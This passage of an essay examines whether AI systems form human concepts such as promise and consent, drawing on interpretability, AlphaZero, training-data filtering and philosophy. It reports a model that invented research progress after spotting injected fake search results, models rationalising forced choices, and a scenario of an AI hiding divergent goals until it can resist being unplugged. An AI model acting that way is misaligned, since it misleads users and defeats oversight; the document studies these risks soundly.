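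Some of a model's processing also doesn't depend on the words it could use to describe it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked it to do. When they swapped the word for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have found "Spanish" in both cases, without showing that the model's answers depended on it and the continuation did not. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might also carry out well-practised bad behaviour without using the representations they can read.

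A model's explanations may leave out what affected its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. They then made it begin its answer by choosing the outcome it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model argued for that outcome as if nothing were wrong. When they made it begin with a factual error, or with a choice that obviously didn't fit the person it was describing, it argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

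In another case, an automated tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", so the model seems to have recognised the trick. It ignored the results and told the user about research progress it had made up, without mentioning that the results seemed fake.

A model's good explanation of why a promise binds is weaker evidence of mastery if the model would have given the same explanation whatever had caused its behaviour. But models' reports do sometimes depend on what happens inside them. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced "soccer" with "rugby" inside the model before it answered, it reported rugby.

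Researchers can also check a model's explanation of its behaviour in a way they rarely can with a person's. Suppose the assistant apologises to the sister and says it did so because her brother had promised to come. Researchers could look for a representation of the promise in the model, remove it, and see whether the assistant still apologises.

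## Systems trained without human material, or with parts of it removed

If researchers remove a model's representation of a promise, the model still has everything else it learned from human text and may use it to compensate. A more drastic test is to keep human material out of training and see which concepts the system develops anyway.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no reward for human-like play, and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a learner very different from a person had arrived at many of the same concepts. But AlphaZero was playing the same game as humans, with the same aim. *Will AGI Learn Alien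 Concepts?* observes that nobody would think to invent a concept like "pawn" without already having the purpose of the game in mind.

AlphaZero also seems to have chess concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

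The researchers treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal state. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. They compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a direction that satisfied

*v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where *z*ₜ⁺ is the internal state on the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ is the state on a worse one. Such a direction might represent something AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions that used few of the network's dimensions, to keep irrelevant information out.

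They then applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it. They trained that version on some of the positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Second, the concept had to fit the internal states produced by AlphaZero's own games better than those produced by human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

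The second filter is a rough test of novelty. The researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, so they compared the positions that arise in the games rather than the players' ideas. A grandmaster might understand an idea that seldom comes up in human play.

Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

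In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad exchange. The sacrifice worked because the pawn's advance had weakened the black king's position. Without that advance, White would have been losing.

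Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had just learned to look for stranger moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers did run a similar comparison with the student networks, which learned much faster from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones.

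Some of AlphaZero's concepts may count as alien, since Schut and colleagues found them difficult to label without oversimplifying. Yet the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them from a few examples. People can therefore sometimes learn a concept that their existing words can't express. The study doesn't show how often this is possible, because the researchers had discarded every concept they couldn't teach to another version of AlphaZero.

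### From chess to promises

AlphaZero needs something like the concept of an opponent, since its search must consider the replies of a side that is trying to win. It has little need for the other core social concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that AlphaZero assumes its opponent plays optimally and has the same information, while people play against fallible opponents. A human player may set a trap because she thinks her opponent will overlook it, but AlphaZero does not need to represent what its opponent believes or might overlook.

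AlphaZero shows that a system can be better than any human at a difficult intellectual task without having the concept of deception or of a promise. This counts against the view that social concepts come with intelligence as such, but not against the claim about AI trained in the human world, because AlphaZero learned in a world without people.

AlphaZero discovered the importance of a safe king by playing chess against itself. It could learn from an enormous number of games because chess has complete rules that a computer can enforce. Nobody can write down the rules of promising in the same way, but developers could put many AI agents in a simulated world and let them trade and communicate. Agents that kept their agreements might find more partners, and something like promising might develop.

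But the agents' version might not match ours. If they had to drive, they would probably all settle on one side of the road, but they couldn't learn from the simulation which side people in Britain use. Convention may also partly determine when a promise lapses. Agents that can't fall ill could give threats, illness and changed circumstances different weight than we do.

People invented promising without having read about it, so human text can't be strictly necessary for the concept. But they already had human drives, including a wish to be liked and admired. Agents without such drives might keep agreements only because they had calculated that breaking one would lose them business. They would be good at predicting which agreements others would keep, but like Hart's observer at the traffic light, they might never develop the idea that one agent owes something to another.

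### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect AI in general to move in this direction. They argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, AI is close to exhausting what it can learn from human data, which does not contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They therefore expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods, and perhaps to reason in ways quite unlike ours. They point out that a system trained to imitate people from thousands of years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and systems that imitate us may likewise have inherited some of our mistakes.

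If they are right, today's language models may be a poor guide to the concepts of later systems. But many of the agents they describe would still deal with people. They discuss agents that help someone get fitter or learn a language, and suggest that users' goals and reports could help determine the reward. Such an agent would have to understand what its user had asked for and when that person was making excuses. Its experience would contain a great deal of human social life, even if its training contained little human writing.

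Systems that developers describe as learning without human data also tend to start with more of it than the description suggests. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for improving a model's reasoning "without relying on any external data". The model writes short computer programs and generates problems about them to solve, which involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructing a program from examples of what it does. A computer runs the programs to check the answers.

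The model receives a reward for each correct answer and another for setting problems of suitable difficulty. If it solves one of its own problems a quarter of the time, it receives 0.75 for setting it. It receives nothing for setting a problem it always or never solves. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and even this was optional. One model's average score on maths and coding tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people.

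Zhao and colleagues' method starts with a pre-trained language model, in their case versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The gains also depended on the starting model: 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion, but only 3.2 points for a Llama model with 8 billion. While solving problems, the models often wrote step-by-step plans in the comments of their programs.

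Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama version occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment". The problems it was trained on were all about programs, so any ideas about people in those chains of thought probably came from pre-training.

*Absolute Zero* therefore shows very little about what a system would be like without human material. It is more relevant to Marks and colleagues' concern that a massive increase in later training could erode what models learned from people. Reasoning about programs gives a model no practice with promises, so its concept of a promise might fade or just go unused. Maths and coding tests can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

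### Building AI that does not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for deliberately leaving models of humans out of AI systems. One reason they gave is that people can then check a system's work more independently. Suppose a system designs a bridge using only physics, and human inspectors approve the design. Their approval is good evidence that the bridge is safe, because the system wasn't trying to please them. If the system instead has a detailed model of the inspectors and searches for a design they will approve, it may find one whose faults they tend to miss, so their approval is much weaker evidence of safety.

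*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that developers might want a system whose ontology includes only fundamental physics, so that it would have difficulty modelling human psychology and using what it learned to manipulate people.

Such a system would be much less useful. It might design a bridge or a protein, but it couldn't help someone decline a dinner invitation. It also couldn't follow loosely worded instructions, so its developers would have to specify every task precisely, and alignment researchers consider misspecified goals one of the main dangers. The proposal therefore suits a narrow technical system better than a general assistant.

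Kumar and Garrabrant also recognise that a system might model people even if nobody intended it to. Records of the load on a bridge, for example, would show peaks on weekday mornings and evenings, smaller ones at weekends and almost none on Christmas Day. A system could predict the load better if it represented something like commuters with jobs and holidays. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses whether developers could lock a system's ontology to prevent such additions. But a system that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn much.

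### Filtering the training data

For language models, the practical version of the proposal is to remove some of the text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They wanted to protect models that anyone can download, because users can retrain such models and undo most safeguards.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To filter the training data, they compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8.4 per cent of the pre-training documents. In a gentler version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, so that stage lost only about 5 per cent of its documents.

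The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous topics when they had to assess each answer separately. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities, including general knowledge and common sense. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred.

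However, the filtered models could still answer questions about the missing information well when given a passage containing the answer. They lacked certain facts but still knew enough general biology and language to understand them.

Showing that a model lacks knowledge is also harder than it sounds. On the original four-option test, anyone who always chose the longest answer would have been right 46 per cent of the time. O'Brien and colleagues had to remove questions that models could answer from the options alone. A test of whether a model lacks the concept of a promise would have the same problem, because a model could get many answers right by choosing whatever sounds most considerate.

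Social concepts would be much harder to filter out than weapons biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but a model could learn the concept of a promise from novels, emails, contracts, news reports and advertisements. Suppose a collection contains 25,000 documents about a laboratory technique and 100 million in which someone makes, keeps or breaks a promise. A filter that catches 99 per cent of each leaves 250 documents about the technique and a million containing promises.

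A list of forbidden words would miss many promises, as the email filter did, and "sorry I couldn't make it" may reveal more about promising than a dictionary entry does. The list would also catch a lot of text that has nothing to do with social life, such as JavaScript code, where a "promise" is an object that stands for a result that will arrive later. Computer systems also control access with "permissions" and "roles", but these terms are not purely technical, because they describe what people may do with one another's files.

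Removing all language about people from the training text would hardly leave enough to make a language model. Even a physics textbook has an author who makes claims, admits what she doesn't know, thanks her colleagues and tells students what they should be able to do. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility, and accepts it in part, that learning a natural language is itself a way of acquiring the ontology its concepts specify.

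Filtering might also make some problems worse. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, but not to precise scientific facts.

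Deception seems closer to the first group, since misleading someone takes no specialised knowledge. A model trained without any text about deception could still learn, through reinforcement learning, that certain messages get higher ratings, and some of those messages might do so by giving people false beliefs. The model would then mislead people without representing this as deception, so developers could not simply tell it to stop deceiving people.

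### Would a removed concept come back?

Whether a model could work out a missing concept depends on what remains in its training data. If a filter deleted the word "promise" from every record but left the behaviour, the learner in the loan example would gain just as much from representing promises, because they would still connect the behaviour in the records.

If a filter removes every paper reporting that a certain mutation helps a virus to spread, guessing the mutation would barely improve a model's predictions, because almost nothing in the remaining text depends on it. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the mutation is not highly redundant, whereas promises are, because many separate parts of the record reveal them. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore strong evidence that filtering can remove technical facts, but weak evidence that anyone could remove a social concept.

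Developers could also try to remove descriptions of promising behaviour, and of intending, owing and releasing. The more they remove, the less the model has to rebuild the concept from, but the less it can do among people. A model that had never encountered promising might also learn about it from its users. One user could explain that he had told his sister he would come and that she was now counting on him. If the model still understood intentions and expectations, it could probably make sense of this, much as the filtered biology models made sense of passages they had never seen. If it didn't, a short explanation would help little.

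A concept that came back this way might be harder to find. The Jacobian lens starts from words, so if a model had worked out the concept of promising without the word, the lens might show only a mixture of words like "later", "sister" and "sorry". An auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the filter had worked or that the model had an alien concept.

Researchers could build a better test by retraining filtered models. They could train a small model on text without promises, then count how many examples of promises it needs before it handles new ones as well as an unfiltered model does. If a few dozen were enough, the model would probably have already formed most of the concept and only needed to learn its name.

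## Whether an AI's concepts could differ from ours where it matters

A model might work out what promising is and lack only the word for it. Even after learning the word, the model might apply it differently than people do. Its concepts could differ from ours in four ways.

| Difference | What it might look like with promises |
|---|---|
| The AI lacks the concept | Nothing in it separates a promise from a prediction |
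| The concept has different boundaries | It counts "I'll try" as a promise |
| The AI has extra concepts | It has a category for agreements between copies of one program, which people have never needed |
| The AI replaces the concept later | After further training, it sorts the same cases by something else |

A user would soon notice if his assistant had no concept of a promise. It would be harder to notice that the assistant's concept had different boundaries from ours, because the assistant would get most cases right. If the assistant had concepts that we lack, it need not misunderstand promises, but its reasoning on other subjects could be hard to follow. If a concept changes after developers have tested it, their results may no longer apply.

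### Could a whole way of thinking be untranslatable?

In the most extreme case, nothing in an AI's thinking would translate into ours. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that this idea makes no sense. Philosophers and linguists had claimed that different cultures and periods use different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience, but Davidson noticed that they described these schemes in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", yet used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

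The argument against a completely alien scheme goes roughly as follows:

1. If we can translate two languages into each other, their speakers share a conceptual scheme.
2. A completely alien scheme would therefore belong to a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. To recognise it as a language, we would need a test that doesn't depend on translating it.
4. The available tests are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
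5. Neither test works without translation.

Most of the argument supports the last premise. You can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Likewise, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. If it sorts the same things as ours does, we can translate at least some of it.

A theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so on the other test an alien scheme would be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson thinks we cannot make sense of truth in another language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required an account of truth for a language to produce, for every sentence in it, a statement like this one: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of each statement translates the sentence quoted in the first.

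Aune (1987) objects that Davidson's argument is strong partly because the philosophers who talk of conceptual schemes have never made the idea clear enough. He also notes that Davidson seems to assume that languages with different schemes cannot be translated into each other. Without that assumption, two people could have different schemes and explain them to each other, perhaps at some length.

Another worry is that the argument infers what could exist from what we could recognise. A dog cannot translate human speech, but people still have concepts. The argument is also about speakers, and an AI might speak excellent English while using different kinds of categories to work out what to say. We could translate its English without learning much about those categories.

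David Jilk, a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, argues that an AI whose ontology had nothing in common with ours could not understand any of our books, including those on physics. It would have to rebuild science from scratch, which takes experiments and therefore time. It would also be bad at manipulating people. He thinks it might take decades or even centuries before it could stop us from unplugging it.

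This argument is convincing for a system trained on text, which learned about electrons and promises from the same documents. Jilk also argues that an AI able to understand our science could probably come to understand our values. That is less certain, because it is possible to understand one without the other. For example, a foreign student may follow a chemistry textbook perfectly and be baffled by a family quarrel.

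### Partial differences and gradual change

Davidson's argument may rule out an AI that is alien in every respect, but it does not rule out one whose concept of consent differs slightly from ours. He says that we can make sense of a local failure of translation because the rest of the translation works. For example, if a language has a word with no equivalent in ours, we can still describe what its speakers apply it to.

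He also denies that there is a clear line between having a different concept and having a different belief. Suppose you see a ketch sail past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in the position of the smaller mast.) Your friend may have misjudged the mast, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he had a good view, the second explanation is more likely.

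An AI assistant might report that the user's sister has consented to a change of date when she never answered. If it wrongly thinks she replied, telling it that she didn't will correct the mistake. If it knows she didn't reply but counts silence as consent, its developers may need many examples to change its concept of consent, and they may not know which other cases it gets wrong.

Davidson argues that we can interpret someone only if we assume they are right about most things. This principle of charity is sensible, but it could make an auditor slow to find small differences between an AI's concepts and ours. An auditor who assumes that the AI uses "consented" in the usual sense will explain its first few odd reports as mistakes about the facts.

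Davidson also discusses a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to ask how we knew the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. Developers could face the same difficulty if they relied on each version of a model to explain the next. Suppose each version disagrees with the one before it on 5 per cent of cases involving consent. The tenth successor could then disagree with the original on as many as half of those cases.

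The model's vocabulary would be a poor guide to such changes. Davidson imagines himself as a "Minister of Scientific Language" who wants people to stop talking about thoughts and intentions and talk about states of the body instead. If they obey, he still can't tell whether they have given up the old concepts, because the new phrases may express the same ones. The model might likewise keep using the word "consent" after its concept had changed, or keep the concept and call it something else. To find out, its developers would have to compare the cases it applies its words to, and the conclusions it draws, with ours.

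### Dogs, physics and pawns

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect alien concepts:

- There may be many ways to divide up reality, and which one a thinker uses depends on its needs and the structure of its mind. What stands out to a human might not stand out to a visitor from another planet.
- Unfamiliar concepts may be more useful. An AI that has to answer difficult scientific questions could do better with mathematical structures that nobody has invented yet.
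- The world itself may be very different from how our concepts represent it. If so, a system that models the world more accurately will move further away from them.

The last two reasons are separate, because a concept could be useful even if there were no single correct description of the universe. A concept's usefulness also has to be weighed against the computation it requires. Calculating the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics would be wasteful when classical mechanics gives the answer. But a new concept can make a whole class of problems easier, and the extra computation matters less to a more powerful system.

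The essay then distinguishes three kinds of concept. Perceptual concepts, such as those of a dog, a table or roundness, are unlikely to become alien once a system has learned to pick out the right things. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are very likely to become alien. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks but have largely kept their concept of a dog.

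Specialised concepts are those we invent for a particular activity, like the pawn in chess. They save effort by leaving out whatever is irrelevant to that activity, such as the grain of a wooden pawn. According to the essay, advanced AI will probably create many specialised concepts for activities that people have never thought about.

Social concepts don't all belong in one of these groups. Promise, permission, consent and role are like "pawn" in that they depend on practices people set up for their own purposes. A system with no contact with people might never invent these concepts, or might invent different ones. But once a system has to deal with human promises, it won't learn what a promise really is from better physics. Certain words are a promise partly because people treat them as binding. So the argument that reality may be alien has little force here.

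This argument is stronger for belief and intention. People use these concepts to explain behaviour, and a better theory of the brain might improve on them. Davidson mentions that the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and J. J. C. Smart thought a serious science of behaviour would need a different way of talking. An advanced AI might find one. It would still need the old concepts to understand people who say "I didn't mean to", but it might stop using them in its own predictions.

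The boundaries of social concepts are not always settled, even among people. Smit and Buekens give the example of Somaliland, whose status as a country is disputed. Suppose an economist finds a trend that holds in Somalia but not in Somaliland. Whether Somaliland is a counterexample depends on whether it counts as a country, which is unclear. An AI could disagree with the economist about this without misunderstanding what a country is.

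A language model seems less likely to lack the core social concepts than to replace them or add others. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current AI systems have to understand what people mean by words such as "honesty" very early in their development. By contrast, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* reproduces a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which a system's concepts become more like ours as it improves, then become alien as it surpasses us.

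People may be able to learn some of the extra concepts, as the grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a way to do this in words. The researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjust the word's internal representation until it captures a concept in some data. They then ask the model to explain the word in English. To check the explanation, they give it to the model in place of the new word and see whether the model behaves the same way.

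This is a better test than whether the explanation sounds plausible, since models sometimes give good explanations of things they didn't do. But it can only succeed where there is an English description short enough to use. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that a system reasoning in concepts nobody else has could easily mislead people about those concepts.

### From electrons to "easy to understand"

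Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's own, developers can't reliably instruct the AI, and any attempt to give it human values will fail. Interpretability would offer only rough correlations that break down in new situations. The AI's concepts would grow stranger as it became more powerful, and it could work out that its goals would diverge from ours and hide this until it was ready to act.

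Corrigibility might be an exception. Wentworth says one of Yudkowsky's hopes is that corrigibility is such a natural concept that even a very alien AI could represent it. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right, which makes it a serious possibility but not the most likely one.

In his reply, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to overlap most with ours for concepts like that of an electron. He expected less overlap for concepts of what one can do with things, presumably because an AI's possible actions differ from a person's. The overlap should be smallest for reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings.

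Ease, for example, is not a property of the environment, and an AI might have nothing like the human feeling of effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky added that the concept of ease is general enough that he wouldn't be very surprised if an AI had a counterpart. But he considers corrigibility and human values heavily reflective, and thinks most people don't notice this because they treat the boundaries of their own concepts as features of the world.

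Another participant asked whether two random people would not have the same problem, since no two brains are alike. One answer was that human brains share roughly the same architecture, while an AI has a different architecture, different senses and different ways of acting. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took this to mean that the difference is one of degree, and asked how much difference is too much. Nobody gave a clear threshold. It presumably depends on the task, since two people who disagree about what counts as rude can still run a shop together.

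One commenter, when asked for examples, listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Martin Randall disputed "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say a couple was never married, while Randall would say they were. He thinks the answer depends on how much weight each of them gives to religion, law and tradition, which is internal to the person judging.

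Randall is right that the verdict depends on people's attitudes, but these needn't be the AI's own. An AI can represent the couple as once married in law and never married according to the Church, and it can learn both facts from records. It has to choose between them only when someone says "married" without specifying the sense. If a user asks it to invite "the married couples", it needs to know what he counts as a marriage, which is a fact about him and therefore part of the AI's environment.

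The same reply partly works for "easy to understand". One commenter said that he could probably learn to predict what an alien species found easy to understand without using the abilities he uses to reflect on himself. When Wentworth returned to the question about a year and a half later, he thought an AI would arguably represent what is easy for a human to understand, since this helps to predict humans. But he did not expect the AI to use the concept as a person does. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility is not really a reflective concept.

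An AI could understand how a reflective concept such as deception applies to people and still have trouble applying it to itself. A sister deceives her brother if she deliberately gives him a false belief. To decide whether an AI assistant has deceived him, we need to know what counts as the assistant doing something deliberately. Human examples give less guidance on that, so the assistant's answer may differ from ours even if it classifies every human lie correctly. Intention and blame raise the same difficulty. It is less serious for marriage, because we don't need to apply that concept to the assistant.

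### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Researchers can also compare the concepts that different networks learn. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features form in many networks. They had found edge and curve detectors in several image-recognition models with different designs, though they called their evidence anecdotal. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. They included networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input, such as images and text.

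Wentworth's example of a gas suggests that some convergence between an AI's concepts and ours might be unavoidable. He argued in 2025 that the same few quantities are useful for predicting the gas whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because their usefulness depends on the gas.

This may not extend to every concept. Someone has to decide which details of the gas to ignore, and different observers could decide differently. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and they do not fit together smoothly. More data might therefore produce a patchwork of representations instead of a single one.

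The evidence from networks is also biased, because researchers more easily notice features they already expect. Many networks have edge detectors, which is unsurprising because these are close to the best way of encoding an image, and researchers already knew of them from neuroscience. But researchers have also found neurons that respond to strange combinations, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. There is much less evidence that networks converge on a concept like "dog", and the fact that many have edge detectors is almost no evidence about whether an AI would share our concept of a promise.

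The most important objection is that the training data come from people. Photographs show what people wanted to photograph, and even satellite images come from instruments that people designed and pointed at places of interest. Networks may therefore be converging on the world as humans record it. This is a good objection to the idea that every intelligent system will find the same concepts. It does not undermine the claim about AI trained in the human world, because a shared human record should make the concepts similar.

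But two networks could agree with each other and both differ from people. When researchers asked several models to rate everyday behaviour, for example, the models tended to make errors in the same direction. Networks could also organise a concept in broadly the same way but differ on which cases it covers. Similar representations are therefore better evidence that an AI has a concept than that its version matches ours.

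### Ants who give instructions

Even a perfect match between an AI's concepts and ours might not be enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a superintelligent AI with options that people could never have imagined and that our concepts fit badly. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he uses an analogy in which ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants understand it.

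He tells the story through imaginary memoirs by the humans. In the first, they build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, because no ant could have asked them to, and when an infection spreads, the humans don't know what to do. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

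Tighter restrictions prevent some disasters but make the humans less useful. If the humans are only allowed to give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease. If they can only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. Conitzer also considers making the ant hill a "sacred concept" that nobody may modify. The humans then colonise the galaxy to protect ants who can never leave Earth, though the ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.

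In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants who could understand such a journey would be very different creatures.

The humans in these stories have all the concepts the ants have, including those of an ant hill and an anteater. Their advantage comes from extra concepts, and the ants' instructions go wrong because they don't cover what those concepts make possible. Our instructions to an AI could still go wrong in the same way if it shared our concepts of a promise and of harm.

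Conitzer acknowledges some of the analogy's limits. He grants that many alignment researchers may have a less extreme system in mind, such as one that is far better than people at engineering but not at everything. People might also be able to understand anything an AI discovered, given enough time and help. He doubts this, and points out that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

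But people can make decisions about things they only partly understand. A patient can choose a treatment without knowing its chemistry if a doctor explains the likely effects and risks. Ants can't ask humans for an explanation, and humans didn't learn to think from books written by ants. An AI trained on human text has at least some of what it needs to explain a new option in terms that people care about. Whether its explanation puts them in a position to agree depends on the AI's concept of agreement.

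### Consent in new cases

Suppose an AI learns about consent from thousands of ordinary cases. Patients agree to operations, tenants let their landlords in, and guests allow someone to photograph them. In nearly all of these cases, a person who consents knows what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse, says yes, and doesn't object afterwards. When someone acts without her consent, she usually objects if she finds out.

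The AI could therefore learn the wrong concept of consent, under which someone consents to any action she would not object to if she learned of it. This concept matches ours in ordinary cases, but not in some situations that an AI assistant could create.

| Case | Most people's answer | The AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The sister knows what a new date involves and freely says yes | She consented | She consented |
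| The assistant moves the dinner without asking, and she would be furious | She did not consent | She did not consent |
| The assistant correctly predicts that she wouldn't mind, and moves the dinner without asking | She did not consent | She consented |
| It tries thousands of messages on a simulation of her and sends the one she is least able to refuse | Doubtful | She consented |
| Her own assistant accepts for her, under a general permission she gave a year ago | People disagree | She consented, if she wouldn't mind |

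Some human writing would help correct the AI's concept. People complain that someone should have asked them even when they would have agreed, and the AI has to predict those complaints. But it could attribute many of them to the person minding after all. To learn our concept, it would need examples of people who don't mind and still say they never consented.

Suppose an AI's concept and the human one disagree in one ordinary case in 200. An auditor who checks 100 ordinary cases at random has about a 61 per cent chance of finding no disagreement. Now suppose the AI works as an assistant, where 40 per cent of its cases are of new kinds and the two concepts disagree in half of those. Its agreement with people falls from 99.5 per cent to about 80 per cent, although its concept has not changed.

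Ten cases of the new kinds would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing the problem. The auditor therefore needs the right kinds of case more than a large number of cases. But she has to think of those kinds first, and the ants could never have thought to test what humans would do with an anteater farm.

Some new cases don't have a correct answer yet. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* describes new things turning up towards one side of an existing category. People then have to debate whether the new things count, and some may want to change the concept to fit the new things, even if it fits some of the old ones less well. A company that sells assistants would have an interest in persuading people that a general permission counts as consent to every dinner.

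People may also use more than one standard. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) discuss concepts with two sets of criteria that usually agree but can conflict. For example, someone might do everything a scientist does, but for money and fame, without caring about knowledge. People can then say that he is a scientist in one sense but not in another. They may likewise judge consent by whether the person gave permission in the recognised form and by whether the decision was really hers. The sister's general permission may meet the first standard but not the second.

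An AI that confidently answered yes or no in such a case would not match our concept, because a good match includes knowing where people disagree. If the sister's assistant accepts the invitation for Friday on her behalf, the user's assistant should be able to recognise that this may not settle the matter, and ask whether she has seen the invitation herself.

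## Understanding a norm without being guided by it

An assistant could recognise that the sister's general permission may not cover Friday, and still go ahead without asking whether she has seen the invitation. It would share our concept of consent but wouldn't act on it. Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them an amoralist, and they have long argued about whether such a person is possible.

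### The amoralist

Suppose a man has promised to visit his sister and agrees that it would be wrong to let her down. He can explain why, and he would say the same about anyone else in his position. He isn't depressed, confused or weak-willed. The fact that it would be wrong has no influence on him, so he stays home to watch a football match.

Unlike the amoralist, most people are moved by their moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), someone who thinks she ought to keep a promise rather than help a stranger ordinarily feels moved to keep it. If she changes her mind about which matters more, her motivation usually changes too. Internalists think that being moved, at least to some degree, is part of making a moral judgement, which would make the amoralist impossible. Externalists think that moral judgements move people only in combination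 with a separate desire, such as the desire for their neighbours' good opinion. On their view, the amoralist happens to lack any such desire.

The philosopher R. M. Hare replied for the internalists that the amoralist uses "wrong" only in an "inverted commas" sense. When the amoralist says that breaking his promise would be wrong, he means that other people call such things wrong. An atheist might similarly tell a visitor that eating meat on Friday is a sin, meaning only that the local people believe it is.

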